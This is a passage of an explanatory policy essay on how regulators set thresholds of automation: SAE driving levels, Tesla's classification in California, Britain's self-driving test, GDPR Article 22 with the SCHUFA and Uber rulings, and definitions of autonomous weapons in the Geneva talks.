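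A lawmaker can also accept a scale that predicts accidents imperfectly. Speed limits are defensible because crashes get worse with speed on average, even though the same speed is more dangerous for unskilled drivers than for skilled ones. The equivalent evidence for levels of automation comes mostly from students, and the few studies of experts are disputed. Someone who wants to ban a level because it causes more accidents should therefore show that it does so in the task concerned.

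A person who believes that a machine should never decide to kill would object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Experiments on recovery from failure cannot refute that view, but automation bias is a serious problem for it. If an officer approves every target without looking, the weapon satisfies a rule requiring human consent even though the machine made the decision.

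## The SAE driving levels and what lawmakers kept of them

Car makers, regulators and journalists often describe automated driving using the six levels that SAE International first issued in January 2014 as standard J3016. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the SAE committee largely adopted levels that the German Federal Highway Research Institute had published in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and added a sixth for full automation. The committee wanted the scale to help lawmakers settle which vehicles a law covers, but it called the levels "technical rather than legal" and attached no requirements to them.

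California wrote some of the SAE levels into its regulations, while Britain used SAE's vocabulary but wrote its own test. The two approaches differ because of how SAE assigns a level.

### How the standard arrives at a level

The SAE levels cover only what SAE calls the dynamic driving task. This task includes tactical decisions, such as when to overtake, and the split-second corrections to steering and braking that drivers make without thinking. It excludes strategic decisions, such as where to go, when to leave and which route to take. Navigation software that chooses the route therefore does not raise a car's level, however much the driver depends on it.

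SAE also requires a driving automation system to perform its part of the task continuously. This excludes automatic emergency brakes and electronic stability control, which step in for a moment and leave the driver's job unchanged. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), an earlier edition, also places ordinary cruise control at level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. It places adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, at level 1.

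The SAE levels cover only continuous driving. Unlike a ban on levels 6 and above of Sheridan and Verplank's list, a ban on SAE levels 3 and above would therefore not need an exception for emergency brakes.

A designer assigns a level by checking which parts of the driving task the system performs. A system that either steers or controls the speed is at level 1, and one that does both is at level 2. At both levels the driver must still watch the road and respond to whatever the system misses. If the system also watches the road and responds to what happens there, it performs the whole driving task and is at level 3 or above.

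The designer then asks who takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. SAE calls this the fallback. A system that ever relies on a person for the fallback is at level 3, and one that can always manage alone is at level 4. A level 5 system can do all of this wherever an ordinary driver could reasonably drive.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
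|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
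| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The conditions in the last column make up the operational design domain. They can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and the presence of lane markings. One feature might work only on motorways in slow traffic, and another only in daylight on a military base.

A level 3 user need not supervise the car but has to respond when it alerts them to take over. SAE International compares this user to a person who hears a fire alarm without having monitored it. The car must keep driving itself for at least several seconds after the alert. The user also has to react to some failures that trigger no alert. If a steering rod breaks and the car pulls sharply to the left, SAE expects the user to feel it and take over, but it does not expect the user to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

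At level 4 the car has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder, switching on its hazard lights and calling for assistance. Many level 3 cars could do this most of the time, and some may stop in their lane if the user ignores a request to take over. They remain at level 3 because SAE does not recognise a "partial" level 4 or a level 3.5.

### A number for the role, not for the danger

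SAE admits that its level numbers combine two separate questions, what the machine does and where it can do it. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers, where little unexpected can happen. A level 3 car that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build, yet a ban on level 4 and above would allow the car and prohibit the shuttle. SAE therefore wants people to state both a feature's level and its operational design domain.

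SAE also calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", by which it means that a higher level need not be better, more sophisticated or later to reach the market. This is narrower than Stevens's sense of the word, in which nominal numbers are only labels, like those on footballers' shirts, and a rule that applied "from number 3 upwards" would make no sense. The SAE levels do have an order in one respect, because each level from 1 to 4 gives the machine a job that the driver kept at the level below. A lawmaker can rely on that order to keep a particular job with a person, but it is a poor guide to which cars are dangerous.

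The levels also give little information about whether a person can take back control. Up to level 3, the system has to disengage immediately when the user asks, but at levels 4 and 5 it may delay. In SAE's examples, a car in a tight curve hands over gradually as the driver begins to steer, and a car in a fast, closely spaced convoy leaves the convoy first, because a human driver might not be able to keep the gap safely. Some vehicles at these levels have no steering wheel or pedals, and their passengers may have only an emergency stop lever. Someone who wants every machine to obey an order to stop could require that directly, which would be more accurate than banning level 4 because many level 4 cars could obey at once.

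### Features, intentions and missing tests

One car can have features at several levels. SAE describes a car with adaptive cruise control at level 1, motorway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and valet parking at level 4. Its owner can also switch everything off and drive at level 0. All these features may share the same cameras and software. The level at any moment depends on the feature in use, so a crash investigator can't determine it from the car's model alone and needs a record of what was switched on, a problem similar to the one faced by airlines with rigid automation levels.

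A feature's level depends on what its manufacturer intended, and it stays the same when people or machines don't perform as intended. If the user of a level 3 feature falls asleep, nobody is ready to take over, but SAE International still classifies the feature as level 3 and still gives the sleeper the role of taking over. A level 5 car does not drop to level 4 because it meets one road it cannot handle. A prototype that its maker intends for level 4 is at level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

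SAE concedes that nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would identify or verify a level. This is because the levels are defined by roles, which depend on the instructions to the user as well as on the design. For example, two identical cars might steer, brake and avoid obstacles, and sound an alert several seconds before reaching their limits. If the manufacturer's manual for the first car instructs the driver to watch the road at all times, and the manual for the second instructs the driver to wait for the alert, the first car is at level 2 and the second at level 3, although no track test could distinguish them.

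Evidence can show that a manufacturer has claimed too high a level. For example, a car designed to call on a remote operator for some fallbacks does not meet the definition of level 4. It is much harder to disprove a claim that is too low. SAE's definitions set minimum capabilities for each level but no maximums, so a car that drives perfectly can still be at level 2 if its maker intends the driver to supervise it. This is a problem for a prohibition, because a company that wants to stay below the threshold has a strong incentive to choose the lower level.

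### Tesla at the border of levels 2 and 3

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to get a permit before testing autonomous vehicles on public roads. Its regulations use "autonomous" for vehicles at SAE levels 3, 4 and 5. Permit holders have had to report collisions and when a test driver took over. SAE International avoids the word but notes that other state laws have also used it for roughly level 3 and above.

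In 2020, Tesla told the department that its city-driving software was level 2 because the driver had to supervise it constantly. Tesla sold the software as "Full Self-Driving". Customers could use it on public roads without the company reporting their trips as autonomous testing.

Whether the classification was correct depended on Tesla's intentions. If the company intended the feature always to need a supervising driver, level 2 was right. If it intended the same feature to drive unsupervised once it was good enough, the department could have relied on SAE's rule for prototypes and called the customers' cars level 4 vehicles under test. Tesla publicly promised driverless cars but instructed drivers to supervise. A regulator would have had to decide whether the promises or the instructions described the feature on sale, and could not have settled that by watching the cars drive.

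Manufacturers have an incentive to classify a car at a low level, which spares them permits and reports, and to give it a name that suggests a high level, which helps sell it. Buyers may then trust the car more than its instructions allow and can become inattentive, as researchers have found in people who monitor reliable machines.

The department said in January 2022 that it would reconsider its view of Tesla's software. Later that year it began proceedings against the company over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and California passed a law against marketing partial automation as autonomous. An administrative judge found in 2025 that Tesla's marketing had been misleading. These measures concerned what the company told buyers, so the authorities did not have to show that the software was at level 3 or 4.

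Federal regulators also acted on systems below level 3. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes involving level 2 systems as well as those involving levels 3 to 5. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the agency concluded that Autopilot, a level 2 system, might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The agency can act on a safety defect in any car, whatever its level of automation.

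### Britain's test of an unwatched car

The British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that advise on law reform, to work out who is responsible when a car drives itself. Their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), followed three consultations that drew 404 written responses. The commissions took much of their vocabulary from SAE, including "dynamic driving task" and "operational design domain", but did not make any SAE level the legal threshold.

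The commissions asked instead whether a feature can drive safely and legally even if nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. A government authority would have to be satisfied that it can before classifying the feature as self-driving. Once such a feature is on, the person in the driving seat is no longer responsible for the driving. The idea of a vehicle that nobody needs to monitor came from a 2018 Act. People the commissions consulted had also repeatedly asked for a clear boundary between helping a driver and replacing one.

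The commissions divided self-driving features into those that need a "user-in-charge" and those that do not. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is fit to drive and can reach the controls. They may have to take over when the car issues a "transition demand", an alert that combines visual signals, sounds and vibration. If they do not respond in time, the car has to stop to reduce the danger. A feature that drives only on motorways would usually need a user-in-charge, because somebody has to drive after the exit. SAE would put such a feature at level 3 or level 4 depending on whether the person or the car performs the fallback, but it could fall into the same British category either way.

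The British test differs from level 3 in what the user must notice. SAE expects the user to respond to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even without an alert. German law similarly refers to "obvious circumstances". After considering these views, along with French and Australian rules on responding to emergency vehicles, the two Law Commissions concluded that the user should have to respond only to a transition demand from the car. A feature that met SAE's definition of level 3 but relied on its user to feel a broken steering rod could therefore fail the British test. The manufacturer would have to make the car detect the failure or cope with it.

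Manufacturers could also no longer settle the matter by declaration. The commissions proposed that a company first obtain technical approval for the vehicle and then apply for authorisation of its self-driving features. The company would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A separate scheme would monitor vehicles in use, and its regulator could issue fines or suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

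This arrangement still leaves most of the evidence with the company. The commissions therefore proposed criminal offences for withholding or misrepresenting safety-relevant information, with liability for senior managers and an aggravated offence where someone dies or is seriously injured. An SAE level carries no such duty, since engineers sharing a vocabulary have little reason to deceive each other, but a company about to lose its product's authorisation may have a strong reason to deceive.

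Parliament adopted most of this approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under section 1, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers intended a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can use that feature to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The Act thus keeps the SAE standard's reliance on the designer's intention but also requires that the vehicle can do what its designer intended.

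The Act also keeps SAE's focus on features and conditions. Each authorisation must identify the feature it covers and the places and circumstances in which that feature may drive. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This resembles one of three standards on which the Law Commissions had consulted. The other two were that the car should be safer than the average driver, and that it should be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

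Below the threshold, the human is the driver and has a driver's duties. The commissions recognised that people who misunderstand or over-rely on driver assistance can cause serious accidents. They proposed making it a crime to describe an unauthorised system as self-driving or to mislead drivers into thinking they need not monitor it, and the Act includes restrictions on marketing. A company that behaved as Tesla did in California could still place its product below the threshold in Britain, but it could not advertise the product as self-driving.

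The British test has an important limit for someone drafting a prohibition on AI autonomy. The commissions had to find a way to introduce automated vehicles safely, and they considered it outside their role to judge whether automation was desirable. Their test therefore permits more automation as the technology improves. A car that needs a watchful driver this year may pass next year after better engineering, and everyone involved would regard that as success. A person who thinks that no machine should ever decide to kill wants a test that machines cannot pass through better engineering.

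### Ten seconds to take over

SAE does not specify how long a handover must last, so an inspector could not tell from its wording whether four seconds was acceptable. In 2016 it asked for "at least several seconds", and in 2021 it asked for enough time for the user to respond appropriately.

UN Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed in its lane on motorway-type roads. If the system demands that the driver take over and the driver does not respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins a manoeuvre to stop. It may begin sooner after a severe failure. The original speed limit for these systems was 60 kilometres an hour, and later amendments raised it to 130.

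In ten seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at 60 kilometres an hour and about 361 metres at 130. The system has to drive safely for that whole distance while the person looks up from a film, works out what is happening and takes the wheel.

If the person does nothing, a car under Regulation 157 has to stop, whereas the water company's software went ahead and closed the valve. Stopping on a motorway has its own risks, but at least under the rule a driver's sleep does not count as agreement. An inspector can measure the ten seconds, and the regulation requires the car to record when the system was on and when it issued a transition demand. Those are better grounds for a finding than the level number the manufacturer chose.

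German lawmakers also wrote their rules in terms of what people and machines must do. Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers to turn their attention away from traffic while an automated function drives, as long as they remain ready to take over. They must take over when the system prompts them, or when it is obvious from the circumstances that the function can no longer work as intended. This is close to level 3, but the statute uses its own definitions rather than SAE's numbers.

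A German law of 2021 goes further and permits vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely. If the vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle within the traffic rules, it must stop safely. It can then propose a manoeuvre, such as driving around an obstruction, for the supervisor to approve or reject. The vehicle drives as a level 4 vehicle would, but it needs a person's consent for these manoeuvres. A law that simply permitted level 4 would not require this consent, and a ban on level 4 would prohibit the vehicle even with it.

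The UN has since added rules on both sides of the boundary. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance systems that leave the driver responsible, and requires them to check that the driver is still engaged. This addresses the danger that remains below the threshold of Regulation 157. By early 2026 a UN working party had also drafted rules for automated driving systems in general, based on safety cases, audits of manufacturers' safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in use. These methods resemble the British ones and do not require an inspector to verify a level.

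### China's national levels

China has made more direct use of numbered levels. Its national standard on driving automation, which took effect in 2022, also runs from level 0 to level 5 and broadly follows SAE. However, it calls level 0 "emergency assistance" and includes functions such as automatic emergency braking, which SAE leaves outside its classification. A treaty that mentioned "level 0 systems" could therefore mean different things under the two standards, although a threshold at level 3 would cause less confusion.

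Chinese regulators have combined the level number with limits on speed and location. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved two level 3 car models for trial use on public roads. One could drive itself in congestion at up to 50 kilometres an hour on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 on certain roads in Beijing. The level specified how the car and driver divided the work, while the restrictions on speed and roads, which SAE would call parts of the operational design domain, limited the danger. Earlier that year the ministry had also told manufacturers not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving, in response to the same incentive that California had encountered.

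SAE's own text may change as well. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, an entry in the German standards institute's list of projects, records a revision of the joint SAE and international standard that began in August 2023. A statute that referred only to "SAE level 3" would leave unclear whether it meant the edition in force when lawmakers passed it or the most recent one. If it meant the most recent one, a committee of engineers could change the scope of the law by editing a definition.

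### Ships and the four degrees

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, went through a similar change of approach. It used four degrees of autonomy in a review of its treaties that its safety committee finished in May 2021. gCaptain, a shipping news site, describes them:

- **Degree one:** seafarers are on board and automated systems support their decisions.
- **Degree two:** people operate the ship from elsewhere, with seafarers still on board.
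- **Degree three:** people operate the ship from elsewhere, with nobody on board.
- **Degree four:** the ship's own systems determine its actions.

The order is a doubtful measure of autonomy. A person on shore may make every decision for a ship at degree three, while software may do much of the work on a ship at degree one. Degrees two and three differ only in whether anyone is on board. That distinction is useful for reviewing treaties that assume a crew, but a ban "from degree three upwards" would prohibit a ship under complete human control.

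In May 2026 the IMO adopted its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, whose definitions do not include the four degrees, although gCaptain reported that the code covers them. The code uses "modes of operation" for individual functions, which can be autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* (2026), a position paper from IACS, the association of bodies that certify ships, says the committee agreed on that working term in June 2023. The code also defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out, which are almost exactly the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished in 2000.

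The best explanation for the change is in a trade-body commentary, *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*. Shahbakhsh (2026) argues that one degree cannot describe a ship on which one function is autonomous, another is under remote control and a third needs people on board. The arrangement may also change during a voyage with the traffic, the weather or the quality of the data link. A ship might steer itself across the open ocean and then be steered by a person on shore as it approaches port. Its owner would have to change its degree during the voyage or choose one that was wrong for part of it.

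The code requires human oversight and control, and each ship's safety certificate must come with a record that includes a summary of how tasks are allocated. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore. Governments have been able to apply the code voluntarily since July 2026. The IMO aims to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036.

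## The European rule on decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions about a person that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. It applies regardless of the technology used, so it covers a loan rejection by a spreadsheet formula as well as one by a neural network.

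Article 22 sets a single threshold rather than a series of levels. The threshold is near the top of any graded scale, where no human takes part in the decision. Unlike the proposals to ban "fully autonomous" weapons, Article 22 is binding law, and courts have had to apply it to companies that denied having crossed that threshold.

### The rule and its exceptions

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions for applying the rule in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) on credit scoring. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

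The rule defines the activity by its effect on a person, so lawmakers did not have to list each system's uses or predict what future software could do. This is an advantage for general-purpose systems, which people can use for many tasks their developers never specified. But people disagree about which effects are significant. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber's software for matching drivers to passengers did not affect drivers enough for the rule to apply (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed two years later. The dispute continues in a collective action by a Dutch foundation, which alleges in its summons (WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*) that Uber's automated ride allocation and pay-setting both breach Article 22.

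The CJEU held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it, although its text describes a "right not to be subject to" them. An organisation may leave a decision to a machine only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

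The exception for decisions authorised by law would be dangerous in a treaty, because governments could use it to permit what the rule forbids. EU members can use it only within limits, since the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must still comply with the GDPR's general principles. If a treaty had no such limits, a state could exempt itself by passing a law.

Read literally, the word "solely" would also let a company escape the rule by paying someone to click "confirm". European data protection regulators addressed this in joint guidance that they last revised in 2018. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Dutch cases, that under this guidance a decision falls outside the rule only if the human involvement is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

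### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. It calculates each score by comparing the person with others who have similar characteristics. One lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

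OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018, but the commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

SCHUFA's position was a reasonable reading of the text. In the four-stage scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, a credit agency analyses information to produce a score, which doesn't even recommend an action. The bank then selects an action and carries it out. A rule aimed at the final choice would apply only to the bank, where an employee might well be involved.

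The CJEU nevertheless found that all three conditions were met. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble uses the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Software produced the score, so the processing was automated. The score also had the required effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

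The judges also reasoned that, if they accepted SCHUFA's view, an agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to another company. Applicants would also lose their right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The agency would not owe them this information because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not provide it because it did not know how the agency calculated the score.

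This reasoning applies the threshold earlier in the process. The judges treated the scoring as a decision in its own right and asked how much the bank's answer depended on it, so they did not need to find out whether anyone at the bank had looked at OQ's application. The same approach would cover the software that cut 500 job applications to three, even if a manager thought hard about the final choice.

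The judgment also makes the threshold depend on facts outside the software. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the outcome rested on a factual finding about how lenders behave. If two banks buy the same scores, one might refuse 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, while the other also considers savings and income and refuses 60. The score would probably be a decision when sent to the first bank but might not be when sent to the second. The agency cannot tell whether its score is a decision by examining its own program, and the judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

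The bank's staff might check every file carefully and still agree with a reliable score 98 times out of 100, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that they have stopped thinking. The CJEU's approach helps identify software that has a large influence on people's lives, but it is a poor measure of how carefully people check the software's output.

The judgment allows credit scoring of this kind only under one of the three exceptions. The CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law supplied one, as the law firm Michalsons notes. The Wiesbaden judges already seriously doubted that it did, because the German statute regulates the use of a score and not its production. The judgment came more than five years after OQ's complaint.

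### What Uber's reviewers did

Four Uber drivers brought the question of token human review before the Dutch courts. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud, such as posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this process involved "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

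On a graded scale, Uber's procedure as described would be well below the top. It required two people's consent, which is more than level 5 of the ten-level list requires.

The Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the reviewers had influenced the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the April 2023 ruling, describes software that applied dozens of rules and employees who had to follow internal protocols. Uber did not explain how these employees had affected the outcomes. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the judges also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and before a final decision. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court (2023), the London chambers of a barrister who advised the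 drivers' lawyer.

Three of the four drivers won on this point because Uber could not show what its staff had contributed to the decisions. The fourth lost because Uber had held a personal interview with that driver before closing the account, which made it plausible to the judges that a human had really been involved. The Court of Appeal graded each decision individually, and although Uber had used the same kind of procedure for all four, three fell above the threshold and one below it. An inspector who graded Uber's system before it went into use could not have predicted that result.

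An interview is still fairly weak evidence of human control. A company could add a five-minute scripted call to every case and accept the software's verdict every time. An inspector would learn more by planting false alarms among the cases, as with the clerk's supplier payments.

TaxiPoint's *Uber adamant ‘meaningful human review’ exists following fresh calls* (2023) reported that Uber was disappointed by the ruling and insisted its human review was real. The Court of Appeal had also rejected Uber's claim that trade secrets justified withholding all information about how it reached the decisions. In October 2023 a Dutch court imposed €584,000 in penalties on Uber for failing to comply, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a summary by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions.

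### New wording in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling is the use of software to assess someone's personal characteristics, such as reliability or creditworthiness. A British court could therefore give weight to a score like SCHUFA's even if a bank employee made the final decision.

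The new test puts into statute what European regulators had left to guidance, but the same Act loosened the restrictions on decisions that fail it. The prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. Most other solely automated decisions are lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could change the threshold without a new Act.

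The European Commission proposed the EU's own revision of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, gives the expected saving as €5 billion by 2029. The Commission wanted to rewrite the article as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Its text keeps the word "solely" but makes the contract exception easier to use, because a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. For example, an online lender would no longer have to worry that a regulator might tell it to hire more staff to make its decisions.

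The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position. The original Article 22 continues to apply until the institutions agree and the changes take effect.

### Decisions just below the threshold

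A threshold at the top of a scale can give people less protection when a human is slightly involved than when no human is involved. Suppose one bank rejects loan applications solely by software and relies on the contract exception. Its customers can demand that a person review their case. At a second bank, an employee spends a minute on each application and has the authority to overrule the software, but almost never does. If that minute counts as meaningful human involvement, and the software's output does not itself count as a decision, the second bank's customers have no right under Article 22 to a fuller review. Yet the software may influence both banks' decisions almost equally.

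Metikoš makes a similar criticism of the right to an explanation. In many cases a person makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part, and the people affected have just as much reason to want to know how the algorithm works. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited this right to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority, applying the same regulation, had granted a request for an explanation in 2020 without requiring that the decision be solely automated.

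European courts could correct some of these weaknesses because people brought cases and judges had power over the companies. OQ knew that a lender had turned her down, and the drivers knew that Uber had closed their accounts. They could ask for records, and a court could penalise a company that withheld them. The target of a military strike has no comparable way to find out how an officer approved it, and a foreign government would rarely see the records either.

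Unless a treaty empowered a court or inspectorate to examine such cases, each government would decide for itself whether its officers' approval was meaningful. A government accused of token review could describe a procedure in which two trained people must agree, as Uber did in 2021. That description persuaded the first court, and only the appeal court tested it against evidence. Drafters who could not count on such an appeal would need to specify in the treaty what information and authority the reviewer must have, when earlier software analysis counts as part of the decision, and which records a government must show to outsiders.

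## Fully autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have been trying to agree on rules for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Many early proposals put the threshold at the top of the scale, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.

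A Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017, has done most of the drafting. It took almost nine years to agree on a description of the weapons it was discussing. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, gave a reason for the difficulty early on. Governments prefer different definitions depending on what worries them, and some had chosen their policy before anyone had settled what it would apply to. A state that wants to keep its missile defences, for example, has a reason to define autonomy narrowly if the definition will lead to a ban.

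### The Pentagon's definition

The best-known definition comes from an internal US Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09. First issued in 2012, it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The department revised the directive in January 2023, and Sari (2026), an international lawyer, still cites that version. The revision changed "human operator" to "operator", but Sari points out that this makes no difference because the directive defines an operator as a person.

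The important word in the definition is "select". A soldier who fires a homing missile at a particular tank has selected the target, even though the missile steers itself. The directive calls such a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. If the operator chooses only an area and a type of target, and the weapon finds the individual targets itself, the weapon is autonomous, even if the operator can veto an attack.

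The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not forbid such weapons. American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment need not mean manual control. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to launch.

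The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. It exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against fast attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The Pentagon can accept such a broad definition because a weapon that meets it only has to go through a review. A ban that used the same definition would prohibit the weapon.

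### China's five features

In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it would support a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but did not want it to forbid developing them. A Chinese working paper from the same month listed five features of the weapons China meant: lethality, autonomy throughout the task, the impossibility of stopping the weapon, indiscriminate killing and the ability to evolve by learning.

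A second working paper, in 2022, used the same five features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added a category of acceptable ones. An acceptable weapon may have a high degree of autonomy if people keep it under control, can suspend it at any time and can use it in line with international humanitarian law, which protects people in war.

Both papers say the features "include" the five but are not limited to them. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five before China would call it unacceptable. A developer could then avoid the ban by removing any one, for example by adding a command that stops the weapon. The ban would also add little to existing law, because a weapon that kills regardless of target is indiscriminate, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

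### Two weapons under both definitions

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it searches for threats, picks one, fires and checks whether it has hit, while the crew watches and can stop it. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there, sometimes for hours, until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source without anyone approving that particular radar as a target.

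Both weapons are autonomous under the American definition, since each selects its own targets after activation. The Chinese features give a different result.

| China's feature | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy after launch |
|---|---|---|
| It has the means to kill. | Yes, although it fires at missiles and aircraft. | Yes. |
| No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task. | No, because the crew supervises it. | Arguably yes, if the launch does not count as intervention. |
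| Nobody can stop it once it has started. | No, because the crew can stop it. | Yes, for any version without a link to its operators. |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets. | No, because it fires only at objects that move like a threat. | No, because it attacks only radars. |
| It learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. | No. | No. |

A ban that used the American definition would prohibit both weapons. Because the definition covers any weapon that "can" select and engage targets, the ban might apply to the Phalanx even on a ship whose captain always kept it in manual mode. Navies would refuse such a ban, since requiring human consent to fire could make the gun useless. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's effective range of roughly 1.5 kilometres in five seconds.

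A ban that used the Chinese features would prohibit neither weapon. That suited China, which had bought Harpies from Israel in the 1990s.

Neither definition accounts for the most worrying difference between the two weapons. The Phalanx guards a small area around a ship, with a crew present, for as long as the threat lasts. The Harpy may fly for hours over land that its operators cannot see, where people and vehicles move about. A rule that addressed this difference would need to mention time and place, which the term "fully autonomous" does not.

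### A scale as a way out

Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of the French parliament, proposed a scale of autonomy for weapons in his 2018 report on a national strategy for artificial intelligence, as a way around the problem of defining autonomous weapons. Governments that could not agree whether a weapon was "autonomous" might at least have agreed that it was more autonomous than one weapon and less than another.

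The scale would have given the experts a shared vocabulary, as the SAE levels did for car makers. But someone would still have had to choose the level at which a prohibition began, and every government would have known which level its own weapons were at. A single level would also have had to describe navigation, searching, choosing a target and firing together. That matters to governments that want to automate some of these functions without restriction. In 2026, for example, Turkey insisted that weapons must still be allowed to navigate and protect themselves autonomously.

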